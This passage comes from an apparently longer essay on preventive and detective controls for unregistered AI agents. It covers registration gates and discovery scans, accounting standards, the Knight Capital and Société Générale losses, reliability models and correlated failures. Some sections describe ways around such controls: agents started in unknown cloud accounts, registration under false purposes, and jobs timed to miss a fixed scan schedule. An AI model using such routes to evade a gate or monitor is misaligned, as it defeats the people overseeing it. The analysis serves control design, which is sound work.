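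Trends in the log are also hard to interpret. If refusals fall from 30 in June to 10 in July, people may have learned to register their agents, or to start them somewhere the gate doesn't cover. If refusals rise to 60, there may be more unregistered agents, or the engineers may have extended the gate to another system. A company that ties bonuses to the number of refusals, or sets a target for reducing them, could therefore be rewarding people for avoiding the gate or for starting more unregistered agents.

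Reviewing the approval log can uncover only those unauthorized actions that went through the approval gate. If someone registers an agent under a false purpose, its log entry looks like any other approval, but a reviewer who investigates a sample of approvals might find it. An agent started in an unknown cloud account bypasses the gate and leaves no entry, so the reviewer would not find it even by investigating every approval.

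Accountants similarly distinguish validity from completeness. In GAO's definitions, records are valid if everything in them really happened and followed the proper procedure, and complete if they include everything that happened. Checking the records against reality can establish validity, but establishing completeness requires starting from reality and looking for what is missing from the records.

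COSO illustrates this with a company that checks the address on each sales order against its customer file. The check makes the orders more accurate, but it cannot show whether the company is processing every approved order. For that, COSO suggests numbering the orders in sequence and looking for gaps. This catches orders that go missing after receiving a number. If a salesperson never enters an order, there is no gap, and the company will learn of it only from another source, such as the customer.

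To estimate M, a company therefore needs evidence that is not derived from the gate's records. The bank's statement gives the bookkeeper such evidence about payments. A supplier's bill for the use of an AI model could serve the same purpose, since the supplier charges for registered and unregistered agents alike. A scan that takes its list of places to search from the registry would not, because it relies on the gate's records. Evidence that doesn't rely on those records is independent in the ordinary sense, but not necessarily in the stricter mathematical sense, which requires that one control's failure not make the other's more likely.

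GAO applies this reasoning to public money. It has agencies consider any existing estimates of improper payments when they judge how well their controls address that risk. Such an estimate shows roughly how much got past the controls, which an agency could not work out from the number of claims it rejected.

Accounts without misstatements are also weak evidence that a preventive control works, so auditors test the control itself under paragraph .B9 of AS 2201. The control may have prevented misstatements, but it is also possible that nobody attempted a fraud that year, that another control caught the errors, or that the auditors missed them. The PCAOB still tells auditors to consider the absence of misstatements when deciding how much testing to do. A misstatement that the auditors do find may change their judgment of the control. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence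 to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

An engineer could test a registration gate directly by trying to start a harmless, unregistered agent and checking whether the gate blocks it. This is better evidence than a month with no reported problems, because the engineer knows there was something to block. But the engineer can only test routes that somebody has thought of, and the gate's designers had the same limitation.

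In the Air Force study, Anderson argued that when a "tiger team", a group of experts who test a computer system by trying to break into it, fails to get in, there is still no basis for calling the system secure, and its state is unknown. The PCAOB has a less demanding standard. It requires reasonable assurance and accepts that an effective control may occasionally fail to operate as designed. Which standard is appropriate depends on who might get around the gate. A few well-chosen tests may be enough if the concern is analysts who forget to register their agents, but they offer much less assurance against someone searching for a route that nobody tested.

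One objection to this premise is that if every route passes through the gate, the gate's log is a complete record, and M can include only agents that the gate let through by mistake. This is correct, but the log can't show that every route passes through the gate. *Stop Means Stop* had to test this by attempting connections to other addresses.

An organization with no detective controls will still discover some of the failures its preventive controls missed, because serious failures often have visible effects, such as missing money, a customer complaint, or an unexpectedly large bill. But it will discover them late, and only if someone is harmed and notices. Data theft is especially easy to miss, because an agent that copies a customer table leaves the original in place.

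### What COSO and GAO recommend

Under COSO's Principle 10, an organization should select and develop control activities that help reduce its risks to acceptable levels. COSO lists points for management to consider, including a mix of control types, but it words this point mildly. Controls "may include a balance of approaches", both preventive and detective, and organizations "usually select a mix". An organization with only preventive controls would not automatically violate the principle, but it would have to explain how those controls reduce the risk enough by themselves.

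GAO's 2025 revision leans further towards prevention. Paragraph 10.12 tells management to design an appropriate mix of preventive and detective controls, "prioritizing preventive control activities where appropriate". Management considers preventive controls first because, according to GAO, they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and are generally effective against fraud and improper payments. It then considers detective controls, and may use both kinds when a particular risk requires it. Paragraph 10.11 says that this applies especially where an unintended event is likely.

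GAO also covers cases where a preventive control would be better but management cannot put one in place. Management must then strengthen its detective controls and carry them out sooner. GAO describes such cases as rare, but they may be more common with AI workloads, since a company often cannot put a preventive control on an account that an employee opened privately.

GAO's order of priority is reasonable, and GAO does not recommend relying on prevention alone. In practice, though, management adds detective controls under paragraph 10.12 when they are necessary, and judging that requires some idea of how much the preventive controls miss. A count of refusals does not show this, so management would need to do at least some checking for missed cases before it could reasonably decide that no detective control was needed.

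## Why detection alone is not enough

A company could do without preventive controls, let everything start, and rely on finding whatever should not have started. It would then not have to think of every route in advance. But finding something afterwards protects people only if three conditions hold:

- Somebody finds the problem before the harm is complete.
- Somebody acts on the finding, and knows enough not to make things worse.
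- It is still possible to undo the harm or limit it.

Each can fail in the case of the missing $9,000. The bookkeeper may find the direct debit only after the payee has taken five more payments. The company may never call the bank, or it may call and learn that the bank can no longer reverse the payment and that the payee has disappeared.

In two large trading losses, signs of trouble reached the firms' staff before most of the damage occurred. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a software error. Société Générale, a French bank, lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 on bets that one of its traders had hidden.

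### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the first case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router to carry out its customers' orders. For each customer's order, known as a parent order, the router sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, depended on a counter to stop it. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program. This left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and Knight did not retest it.

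In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code for the router and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so that it would switch on the new code instead. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Technicians began installing the new code in stages on July 27, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed.

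The program began on August 1. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded those parent orders as complete but did not pass the information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault.

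Knight's senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, so detection was reasonably prompt by ordinary standards. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. It produced no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, which the position passed in less than a second if it grew evenly. No one watching a screen could have enforced that limit, and Knight had not linked it to any system that would stop the orders.

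The response then made matters worse. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common way to fix a bad software update, but here that version contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began making the same error as the eighth.

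The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event if it had monitored the emails, which arrived up to 89 minutes before the market opened. But a message that Power Peg was disabled might not have alarmed an employee who knew that Knight had abandoned it nine years earlier. Somebody would have had to ask why the router was generating messages about it at all.

Knight had also received a smaller warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

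### Why the SEC requires checks before an order is sent

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. A tool that only reports the resulting trades does not meet these requirements, even if someone watches it closely.

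The timing matters because an order is much harder to take back once someone has accepted it. Stopping a child order before Knight's router sent it would have cost almost nothing. Once a buyer or seller had accepted it, Knight could generally get rid of the shares only by trading again at whatever price it could find. Automated systems can make thousands of such commitments before a person has understood the first. The SEC's order describes how their speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

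The harm also reached people outside the firm. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's erroneous trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The SEC wrote the rule to protect other market participants and the financial system as well as the firm itself. If Knight had been risking only its own money, the case for letting it choose between blocking orders and only monitoring them would have been stronger.

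A check also has to be in the right place. Knight had controls against erroneous orders at several earlier points, but the 212 parent orders that passed through them were correct. The error arose later, when the router divided them up. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having no adequate check immediately before the router's orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight did have one control at about this point, a cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price. The cap did not apply to orders that customers had placed in advance for the opening auction, which included the 212.

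An automatic stop can work without identifying what has gone wrong. If Knight had set a capital threshold for the whole firm and connected it to the router, orders would have stopped once the position grew too large, whether the cause was old code, test data or a typing error. The firm already had an automatic shutdown, triggered by profit and loss limits, for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had not extended the idea to the router.

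Besides preventive controls, the rule requires brokers to review regularly whether their controls work, and their chief executives to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight had carried out reviews, but its initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they operated as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or the monitoring tool's inability to stop an order. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

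### Société Générale's 74 alerts

Staff at Société Générale had more than a year to notice what Jérôme Kerviel was doing, so speed was not the main problem. Kerviel worked on a desk where traders were meant to hold positions that largely offset each other, so that the bank took little risk on the direction of the market. From 2005 he made unauthorized one-way bets and hid them by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction. He cancelled the fictitious trades before anyone was due to confirm or settle them, and replaced them with new ones. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, identified 947 fictitious trades of this type and 115 pairs of trades that hid his profits.

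By the end of October 2007, his bets on a fall in stock indexes had grown to €30 billion. He closed that position in November, and at the end of December he had no hidden index bets open and a concealed profit of about €1.5 billion. Between January 2 and January 18, 2008, he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank closed this position from January 21 to 23 at a loss of €6.4 billion, which the earlier profit reduced to €4.9 billion.

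The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as any email exchange that involved a control department and revealed an anomaly. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Sorting the alerts by type of check shows how staff dealt with them.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | What staff did |
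|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, notified Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| The desk's results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; superiors who heard about the anomalies did not react |
| The desk's trade records against the back office's | 10 | 9 | Followed procedure without verifying his answers or telling their superiors |
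| Large changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Checked that internal management data explained the balances |
| Trades between companies in the group | 5 | 5 | Accepted that there had been an error over the counterparty, and did not report even large amounts to their superiors |
| Exposure to each counterparty | 2 | 2 | Passed the alert to a support team, which did not try to understand his explanation |
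| Capital required by regulators | 1 | 1 | Kept asking questions until the fraud came to light |
| Other checks | 11 | 8 | Mostly followed procedure and went no further |

One of the last alerts, on January 7, concerned eight fictitious trades that created a very large exposure to a single counterparty (the other side of a trade). The amount was so high that staff suspected an error. The next day an employee asked Kerviel for an explanation, and she later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on January 9. The exposure disappeared from the daily report, and on January 10 the staff treated the problem as solved.

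The matter would probably have ended there, but the accounting department had already received a copy of the data on January 8. Its staff used the copy to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold, and on January 15 they noticed the same eight trades. Kerviel could cancel trades in the live system but not in the copy. He offered several more explanations, named a different counterparty and forwarded a forged email, but this time the staff kept investigating. On Saturday, January 19, the bank checked with the supposed counterparty and learned that the trades were fictitious.

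The same check on January 8 would probably have exposed them eleven days earlier, while Kerviel was still building his position. Nobody can say how much that would have saved. The bank would have found a profit if it had discovered the fraud on December 31, and the eventual loss also depended on how markets moved when the bank sold.

### Whether detection or response failed

Response failed more often than detection did. Most of the 39 directly linked alerts came from checks that had worked, because they had shown an employee a fictitious trade. In July 2007, for instance, staff noticed a €7 billion trade with a placeholder instead of the counterparty's name. Even without suspecting fraud, an employee could have asked who had agreed to a trade of that size and insisted on an answer from someone other than the trader.

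The Commission bancaire, then France's banking regulator, reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. It found that control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies over investigating them (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). This approach is a poor defence against someone who can clear an anomaly by cancelling a trade. The regulator also found that the bank's own auditors had already identified some of the weaknesses and recommended tighter procedures for changing and cancelling trades. The bank had been slow to act on that finding as well.

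Individual carelessness explains little of this. Société Générale's inspectors found only three cases in which staff had departed from procedures that might have revealed the fraud. Otherwise, staff followed the procedures, which often required them to make two figures agree but not to find out why they had differed. In the PCAOB's terms, this is mostly a deficiency in design.

Detection had gaps too. The bank had no checks on positions with a high face value or on cancelled or modified trades, although cancellation was central to the scheme. The inspectors thought such checks would probably have revealed the fraud. The Commission bancaire added that the bank had no tool to show when many anomalies came from the same trader. The control departments divided their work by product, so each employee saw too few of the anomalies to recognize the pattern.

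The count of 74 reflects some hindsight, since the inspectors compiled it knowing whose trades to look for. They also searched the bank's other trading activities for Kerviel's techniques and for other warning signs, such as traders who rarely took vacations. They found 315 people whose profiles needed examination, but none had used his methods. Signs that look damning in a list about one man were evidently common across the bank. This helps explain why busy staff dismissed them, though it does not excuse accepting an explanation they could not follow.

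What Kerviel's superiors knew is also disputed. They denied all knowledge, and the inspectors concluded that they were unaware of his methods and the size of his positions. Kerviel insisted from the start that they knew. Mediapart, a French news site, describes a later report that questioned the denials, partly because the alerts became so frequent in 2007. If the doubts are justified, better alerts would not have helped much, because the people receiving them already knew enough to act.

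Prevention might have spared the staff many of these alerts. Traders on Kerviel's desk could create, change and delete trades directly in the bank's software. The bank had a project to remove this ability but had not yet extended it to his desk. Its trading limits were also weak as preventive controls. The desk had no limit on gross positions (the total before offsetting trades are subtracted), so a large fictitious bet could cancel out a large real one. Traders often exceeded the limits that did exist, which the regulator found worked more as warning signs than as binding limits.

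### Harm that can and cannot be undone

Harm is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier situation without too much expense or effort, and irreversible if nothing can. A wrong ledger entry is reversible, but the harm is irreversible once strangers have copied a customer's address, because no one can be sure that they have deleted every copy. Compensation may make up for some irreversible harm, but only if the victims can prove their loss and somebody can pay.

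Much harm falls between the two, because a company can stop it from growing but cannot undo what has already happened. On January 20, Société Générale could remove the risk of further losses by closing Kerviel's position, but it could not sell at the prices he had paid. According to the *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), a French government report on the affair, the sale took three days in markets that were already falling sharply, and the bank's trades reached 8.1% of the day's volume in one type of index future. The bank kept the problem secret until it had finished, with the market regulator's agreement, and Eurex, the exchange that handled most of the sale, considered it very professional. The bank still lost billions, even though the corrective control worked about as well as one could hope.

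Reversible harm can become irreversible if nobody acts. A bank may be willing to recall a payment on the first day but not after a month, and a stockbroker can withdraw an order only until someone accepts it. A detective control therefore has to catch an action while it can still be undone, and the time available depends on the action. A daily scan may be frequent enough for an agent that writes faulty summaries into an internal folder, where someone can delete them, but it offers little protection against an agent that can email the customer table to an outside address within a minute of starting. To prevent that, a company needs a control that acts before the email is sent.

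Making actions easy to undo can weaken detection. Société Générale let traders cancel trades so they could correct honest entry mistakes, but one of them, Jérôme Kerviel, used the same feature to remove evidence. Reversal is safer when the system records each one and a different person reviews the record.

### What "timely" means in AS 2201

The PCAOB recognizes that late detection is worth less. Paragraph .A5 of AS 2201 requires reasonable assurance of "prevention or timely detection" of any unauthorized acquisition, use or disposal of a company's assets that could materially affect its financial statements. "Timely" applies only to detection, and prevention doesn't need the qualifier because a control that prevents a theft has acted soon enough.

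The PCAOB does not define "timely" separately or give a number of days. A control is deficient if it does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements "on a timely basis" in the normal course of their work. A material weakness, the most serious kind of deficiency, exists when there is a reasonable possibility that controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in the annual or interim financial statements on a timely basis. These definitions suggest that detection is timely if the company can still correct the misstatement before it publishes the statements.

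By that standard, the bookkeeper who finds the $9,000 on April 2 may well be in time, even if the money is gone for good. Knight's staff noticed their problem within minutes, long before any financial statement. Nothing in the definitions requires a company to find a theft soon enough to recover the money, although paragraph .A5 arguably sets a higher standard, since it covers protecting assets as well as reporting on them.

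Someone who wants to prevent the loss itself needs an earlier deadline. For this purpose, detection is timely if the problem can be found and stopped before the harm becomes irreversible. The scan that found the agent on Wednesday left the engineer five days before it was due to send out customers' data the following Monday. At Knight, irreversible harm began with the first erroneous trades. An organization that writes "timely detection" into its control objectives should state which deadline it means and include the response in the time it counts.

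### What detection still does better

Defenders of detection can reply that people cannot write a rule against something they have not imagined. Nobody at Société Générale designed the capital calculation to catch invented trades, but it exposed Kerviel because eight huge trades affect the bank's required capital whatever the reason for them. Knight's monitoring tool showed the unwanted shares piling up even though no one had expected Power Peg to run again. A detective control that measures results can catch problems with many different causes.

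Some preventive controls share this advantage, such as the capital threshold in the market access rule, which stops orders regardless of their cause. But a preventive control usually has to allow or refuse each order at once, whereas a detective control can prompt a question without holding up legitimate work. In November 2007, Eurex wrote to Société Générale with questions about Kerviel's strategy, including one about purchases of 6,000 futures contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. Large banks have good reasons to make purchases of that size, so an exchange could hardly ban them all, but it could reasonably ask about one.

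Trading continued while the bank prepared its reply, so an honest trader would have lost nothing. This benefit explains why a business might prefer to treat its limits as warnings. But the protection then depends entirely on what people do with the answer. The bank's compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanation and checked it only by sending it to his manager, who did not react.

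## How much protection two imperfect controls give together

Suppose a registration gate misses 2% of the unregistered workloads that people try to start, and a discovery scan misses 20% of those it looks for. If the scan does as well against workloads that got past the gate as against workloads in general, the two controls together miss 20% of 2%, which is 0.4%, or one workload in 250. This figure doesn't account for how long the other workloads ran before the scan found them. The assumption that the scan does equally well against both groups may also be wrong, a problem accountants ran into in the 1970s, soon after one of them proposed a formula for the reliability of a control.

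### Cushing's formula

Cushing (1973), in *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*, applied reliability theory, which engineers use to calculate how often a machine made of fallible parts will work. *The Accounting Review* published the paper in 1974, and Vasarhelyi reproduced its general formula in his 1980 survey. For one check on one type of error, it is:

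R′ = R·P(s) + R·(1 − P(s))·P(d) + (1 − R)·P(e)·P(c)

R is the probability that an item, such as a payment, is correct before the check, and R′ is the probability that it is correct afterwards. The other symbols describe the check and the people who respond to it:

- P(s) is the probability that the check raises no alarm when the payment is correct.
- P(d) is the probability that, after a false alarm, somebody realizes the payment was correct and leaves it alone.
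- P(e) is the probability that the check raises an alarm when the payment is wrong.
- P(c) is the probability that somebody then corrects the wrong payment.

The first term covers correct payments that raise no alarm. The second covers correct payments that stay correct after a false alarm, and the third covers wrong payments that somebody catches and corrects.

Suppose there are 100,000 payments, with R = 0.95, P(s) = 0.99, P(d) = 0.9, P(e) = 0.8 and P(c) = 0.9. Before the check, 95,000 payments are correct and 5,000 are wrong. The check wrongly flags 950 of the correct ones. Staff recognize 855 of these as false alarms and introduce errors into the other 95 by trying to correct them. The check also flags 4,000 of the wrong payments, and staff fix 3,600 of them. That leaves 98,505 correct payments, so R′ is about 0.985.

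Most of this improvement depends on how staff respond to alerts. If they fixed only a tenth of the wrong payments they were alerted to, the check would still detect 80% of errors, but R′ would be only about 0.953. Similarly, Société Générale's control departments often received alerts about Kerviel's trades but then accepted his explanations.

False alarms can also make a control do more harm than good. Suppose the same check runs on a process that gets 100 payments in 100,000 wrong. Staff now fix 72 wrong payments and spoil about 100 correct ones, which leaves about 128 wrong. With these probabilities, the check does harm whenever fewer than about 139 payments in 100,000 are wrong before it runs. A company that improves its preventive controls may therefore need a more accurate detective control, or at least staff who are better at recognizing false alarms. Knight's technicians similarly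 broke seven working servers when they removed the new code from them.

For a second check, R′ becomes the new R. Repeating the check above would raise the number of correct payments from 98,505 to about 99,483, and a third round would raise it to about 99,756. Further rounds would never raise it above about 99,861, because at that point staff would spoil as many payments as they fixed. When there are several types of error, Cushing's model multiplies the reliabilities for each type. If payments can go wrong in five ways, and the reliability for each is 0.985 after the check, only about 93% of payments are free of all five errors.

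Vasarhelyi complained that the approach does not distinguish between types of control or between types of error. A second signature and a bank reconciliation with the same four probabilities would get the same score, although only the second signature can stop money from leaving the account.

### Following errors through a payroll

A few weeks after Cushing's working paper, the University of Illinois issued another attempt to quantify internal control, *A Stochastic Model of the Internal Control System* (Yu and Neter, 1973). Yu and Neter followed the documents in an imaginary payroll system through sixteen operations, such as punching time cards and signing paychecks. At each point a document was in one of four states: no errors, a monetary error (such as the wrong pay), a non-monetary error (such as the wrong hours), or both. A table for each operation gave the probabilities of moving from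 one state to another.

People in the payroll system could create errors as well as remove them. One payroll clerk received time cards with a 3.4% error rate and passed on documents with a 7.5% error rate. The controller later reviewed the paychecks and approved 87% of those with only a monetary error and 65% of those with both kinds of error. A bank reconciliation raised the share of error-free documents at the end of the process from 88.9% to 99.2%.

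Yu and Neter concluded that the reconciliation clearly helped, but they had made up the data to demonstrate the method. They assumed that the reconciliation would correct 85% to 95% of the documents with errors and would never introduce an error into a correct one, which practically guarantees the result. Those correction rates would be far too high for wages paid to a nonexistent employee, because a reconciliation misses them just as it misses a forged invoice.

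Real probabilities would be hard to obtain. With four states, the table for one operation has sixteen entries, and a third kind of error would increase that to eight states and 64 entries. Yu and Neter hoped auditors would estimate the entries by sampling documents, but acknowledged that cost might be an obstacle. Srivastava (1982) later used set theory to develop reliability models of accounting controls, and tried to validate a model in the field.

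### How long an unregistered workload runs

In both models from 1973, an item is either right or wrong at the end, and how long it was wrong makes no difference. For AI workloads, that duration usually matters. An unauthorized workload's dwell time is how long it runs before it is found. A simple model with invented numbers can show how a gate and a scan affect dwell time.

Suppose the scan runs every T days and takes no time. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that one scan finds an unregistered workload that is running at the time. (This s is unrelated to Cushing's P(s).) Unregistered workloads start at random times and run until the scan finds them, and an engineer then removes them immediately.

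A workload that starts at a random time waits half an interval, on average, for its first scan. If each scan has the same chance of finding it, the average number of scans needed is 1/s, so the workload runs for an average of 1/s − 1 further intervals after the first scan. Adding the two parts gives:

Mean dwell time = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With a daily scan and a sensitivity of 0.8, this is 0.75 days, or 18 hours. *Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023), a lecture on quality control, gives an equivalent formula for factories where an inspector samples a production line at fixed intervals. The formula calculates the average time between something going wrong on the line and a sample revealing it.

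Some workloads can stay undetected for longer than average. The first scan finds 80% of the workloads, the second brings the total to 96%, and the third to 99.2%. If 200 unregistered workloads started every day, eight of them would remain undetected after two scans.

A result from the study of queues relates dwell time to the number of workloads running. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) explains that the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. In its example, a wine drinker buys 96 bottles a year and has about 160 in her cellar. She can calculate that bottles stay there for an average of 160/96 years, or 20 months, without any record of when she drank them.

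If people try 200 times a day to start unregistered workloads and the gate stops 98% of those attempts, four a day get through. The table compares the possible combinations of controls.

| Controls | Unregistered workloads starting each day | Mean dwell time | Number running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | No limit | 6,000 after 30 days, and rising |
| Gate alone | 4 | No limit | 120 after 30 days, and rising |
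| Scan alone | 200 | 18 hours | About 150 on average |
| Both | 4 | 18 hours | About 3 on average |

Little's Law applies only to the last two rows. It requires a steady state, in which workloads leave about as fast as they arrive, and workloads in the first two rows never leave. The gate alone looks better than the scan alone for about the first month, but more than 150 workloads have got past it after 38 days, and 1,460 after a year. A gate that stopped 99.8% of attempts would take ten times as long to let through any given number of workloads, but the total would still keep growing.

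The last two rows also average over a daily cycle. With both controls, about five unregistered workloads are running just before each scan and about one just after it. With the scan alone, the number falls from 250 to 50. A company that counts unregistered workloads right after a scan will therefore underestimate its exposure during the rest of the day.

The two controls work well together because the gate reduces how many workloads get through and the scan reduces how long each one runs. Halving the gate's misses, from 2% to 1%, halves the average number running. Scanning twice as often has the same effect, though more frequent scans cost more. Making the scan more sensitive has a limited effect, because even a perfect daily scan would leave workloads running for an average of 12 hours. An average of two would still be running at any time, compared with three at a sensitivity of 0.8.

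Slow removal can matter more than any of these. If an engineer takes a week to remove each workload after the scan finds it, workloads run for an average of 7.75 days instead of 18 hours, and the average number running rises from three to 31, even though the gate and the scan work as well as before.

### Jobs that finish between scans

The formula for dwell time assumes that workloads run until a scan finds them, but many stop sooner. If a job runs for ten of the 1,440 minutes in a day, the chance that an instantaneous daily scan takes place during the job is about 0.7%. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance that the scan finds it is about 0.6%.

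If all 200 attempts a day were for jobs of this kind, the gate alone would stop 196 of them, while the scan alone would miss about 199. Adding the scan to the gate would make almost no difference to the four jobs that got through. The company would have to scan every 16 minutes, or 90 times a day, to have even a 50% chance of seeing one ten-minute job.

For short jobs, a company should count how many finish unseen, because the average number running is misleading. Four such jobs a day, at ten minutes each, average about 0.03 running at any moment, roughly a hundredth of the three in the table. But if each job can copy a customer table in ten minutes, about 120 of them could have done so by the end of the month.

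A job that repeats gives the scan more chances to find it. If the job runs once a day at a random time, a daily scan has about a 15% chance of finding it at least once in 30 days. But if the job always runs at 3 a.m. and the scan always runs at 2 a.m., the chance is zero, however many months both continue. Calculations like these assume that the two schedules are independent, which they are not if both are fixed. Running the scan at a random time each day would restore the 15%.

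### Bodnar's objection

Cushing's formula multiplies probabilities, and in 1975 the accounting researcher George Bodnar questioned whether this is valid for controls. Multiplying the controls' individual failure probabilities gives the correct answer only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that one control's failure does not change the other's probability of failing. Otherwise, one has to multiply the probability that the first control misses something by the probability that the second misses it *given that the first has*.

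In the example at the start of this section, the gate missed 2% of workloads and the scan missed 20%. If the scan also misses 20% of the workloads that got past the gate, 0.4% (2% × 20%) get past both. If whatever gets a workload past the gate always hides it from the scan too, 2% get past both and the scan adds nothing. A team that designs its scan around the gate's known weaknesses might find nearly everything the gate misses, and then less than 0.4% would get past both.

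Bodnar drew on Douglas Carmichael's 1970 argument that internal control has to assume independence, because people commonly believe that such control collapses when employees collude. Vasarhelyi wrote that Bodnar had raised the problem of independence without satisfactorily resolving it, but Vasarhelyi did not resolve it either. He wrote that combined controls could have additive, multiplicative, counteractive or neutral effects on a given type of error, and that finding the rules for these effects would take experiments.

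Yu and Neter's model also required independence, but they did not consider this a serious restriction because financial systems typically keep people's work separate to reduce errors. That assumption is reasonable for typing mistakes but poor for collusion. Yu and Neter did warn that changing a control could undermine the independence the model relied on.

Auditors still face the same problem, because their standard model multiplies the risk that an error arises, the risk that the company's controls miss it and the risk that the audit misses it. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, described an experiment in which 124 senior auditors and managers assessed the first two risks in eight cases. The two assessments were positively correlated, so the auditors did not treat the risks as independent. This suggests that experienced auditors distrust simple multiplication, although the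 experiment did not measure how often real controls fail together.

The assumption that controls fail independently also affects how much testing auditors do. Jackson (2016), in *The Auditor's Sampling Decision in The Presence of Redundant Internal Controls*, considered two controls that each fail on 1.5% of transactions. An auditor might estimate that both fail on 0.0225% of transactions (1.5% squared) and therefore examine a much smaller sample. If the failures tend to occur together, the auditor has underestimated the risk, and the smaller sample makes the mistake harder to discover.

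### Failures with a common cause

Nuclear plants have duplicate pumps, valves and generators so that the plant stays safe if one fails, but the duplicates can fail together. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Hemphill (1988) wrote that risk studies and operating experience had shown that failures could not be assumed to be independent. Multiple failures with a common cause, such as a design flaw, an operator's error or faulty maintenance, were the main reason that safety systems were unavailable.

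One way to allow for this is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that result from a common cause. Suppose it is 10% for each of Jackson's two controls, and that the common causes always disable both. Both controls then fail on about 0.15% of transactions because of a common cause, and on another 0.02% by coincidence. The total is about seven times what Jackson's multiplication gives, because even a small amount of dependence can account for most joint failures.

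Kelly and Hemphill found that the beta factor could overestimate the true probability by several orders of magnitude, especially in systems with many duplicate parts, although it was valid for systems with two. They compared methods on simulated failures because there were so few real ones. A beta factor for pumps also doesn't transfer to software, because two pumps of the same design have more in common than a gate and a scan, which do different jobs at different times.

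The kinds of shared cause that engineers look for are more useful than the engineers' numbers. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) distinguishes, among other things, between systems that rely on the same supporting equipment and components that share a design or a maintenance process. A gate and a scan could be linked in either way. Both might stop working when the company's login service fails, or one team might maintain both and make the same mistake in each because it misunderstands a cloud service.

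After a failure, plant operators often try to show that it was isolated by testing the backup or pointing out that the backup's small parts are different. The NRC does not lower its estimate of the risk when the backup passes, because the underlying cause may be an organizational one that has not yet affected the backup. By the same reasoning, buying the gate and the scan from different suppliers would not make them independent if both depended on one employee's list of the company's cloud accounts.

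The choice of supplier may matter even less if both controls use AI models to recognize unregistered workloads. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

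Neither result directly gives a figure for a gate and a scan. If the question is whether a program is an AI workload, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The protection from two controls depends on how often both are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so all fifteen were wrong on 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000. Some of the difference may come from badly written questions, which would mislead every model.

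The study found that a majority vote of the fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. With a gate and a scan, the company can act if either one raises an alarm instead of relying on a vote, so the more relevant comparison is between the 9.5% of cases the best model got wrong and the 1.6% that every model got wrong. A second control is still worth having, but acting on any alarm also means acting on more false ones, which brings back the harm in Cushing's formula.

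### A shared blind spot

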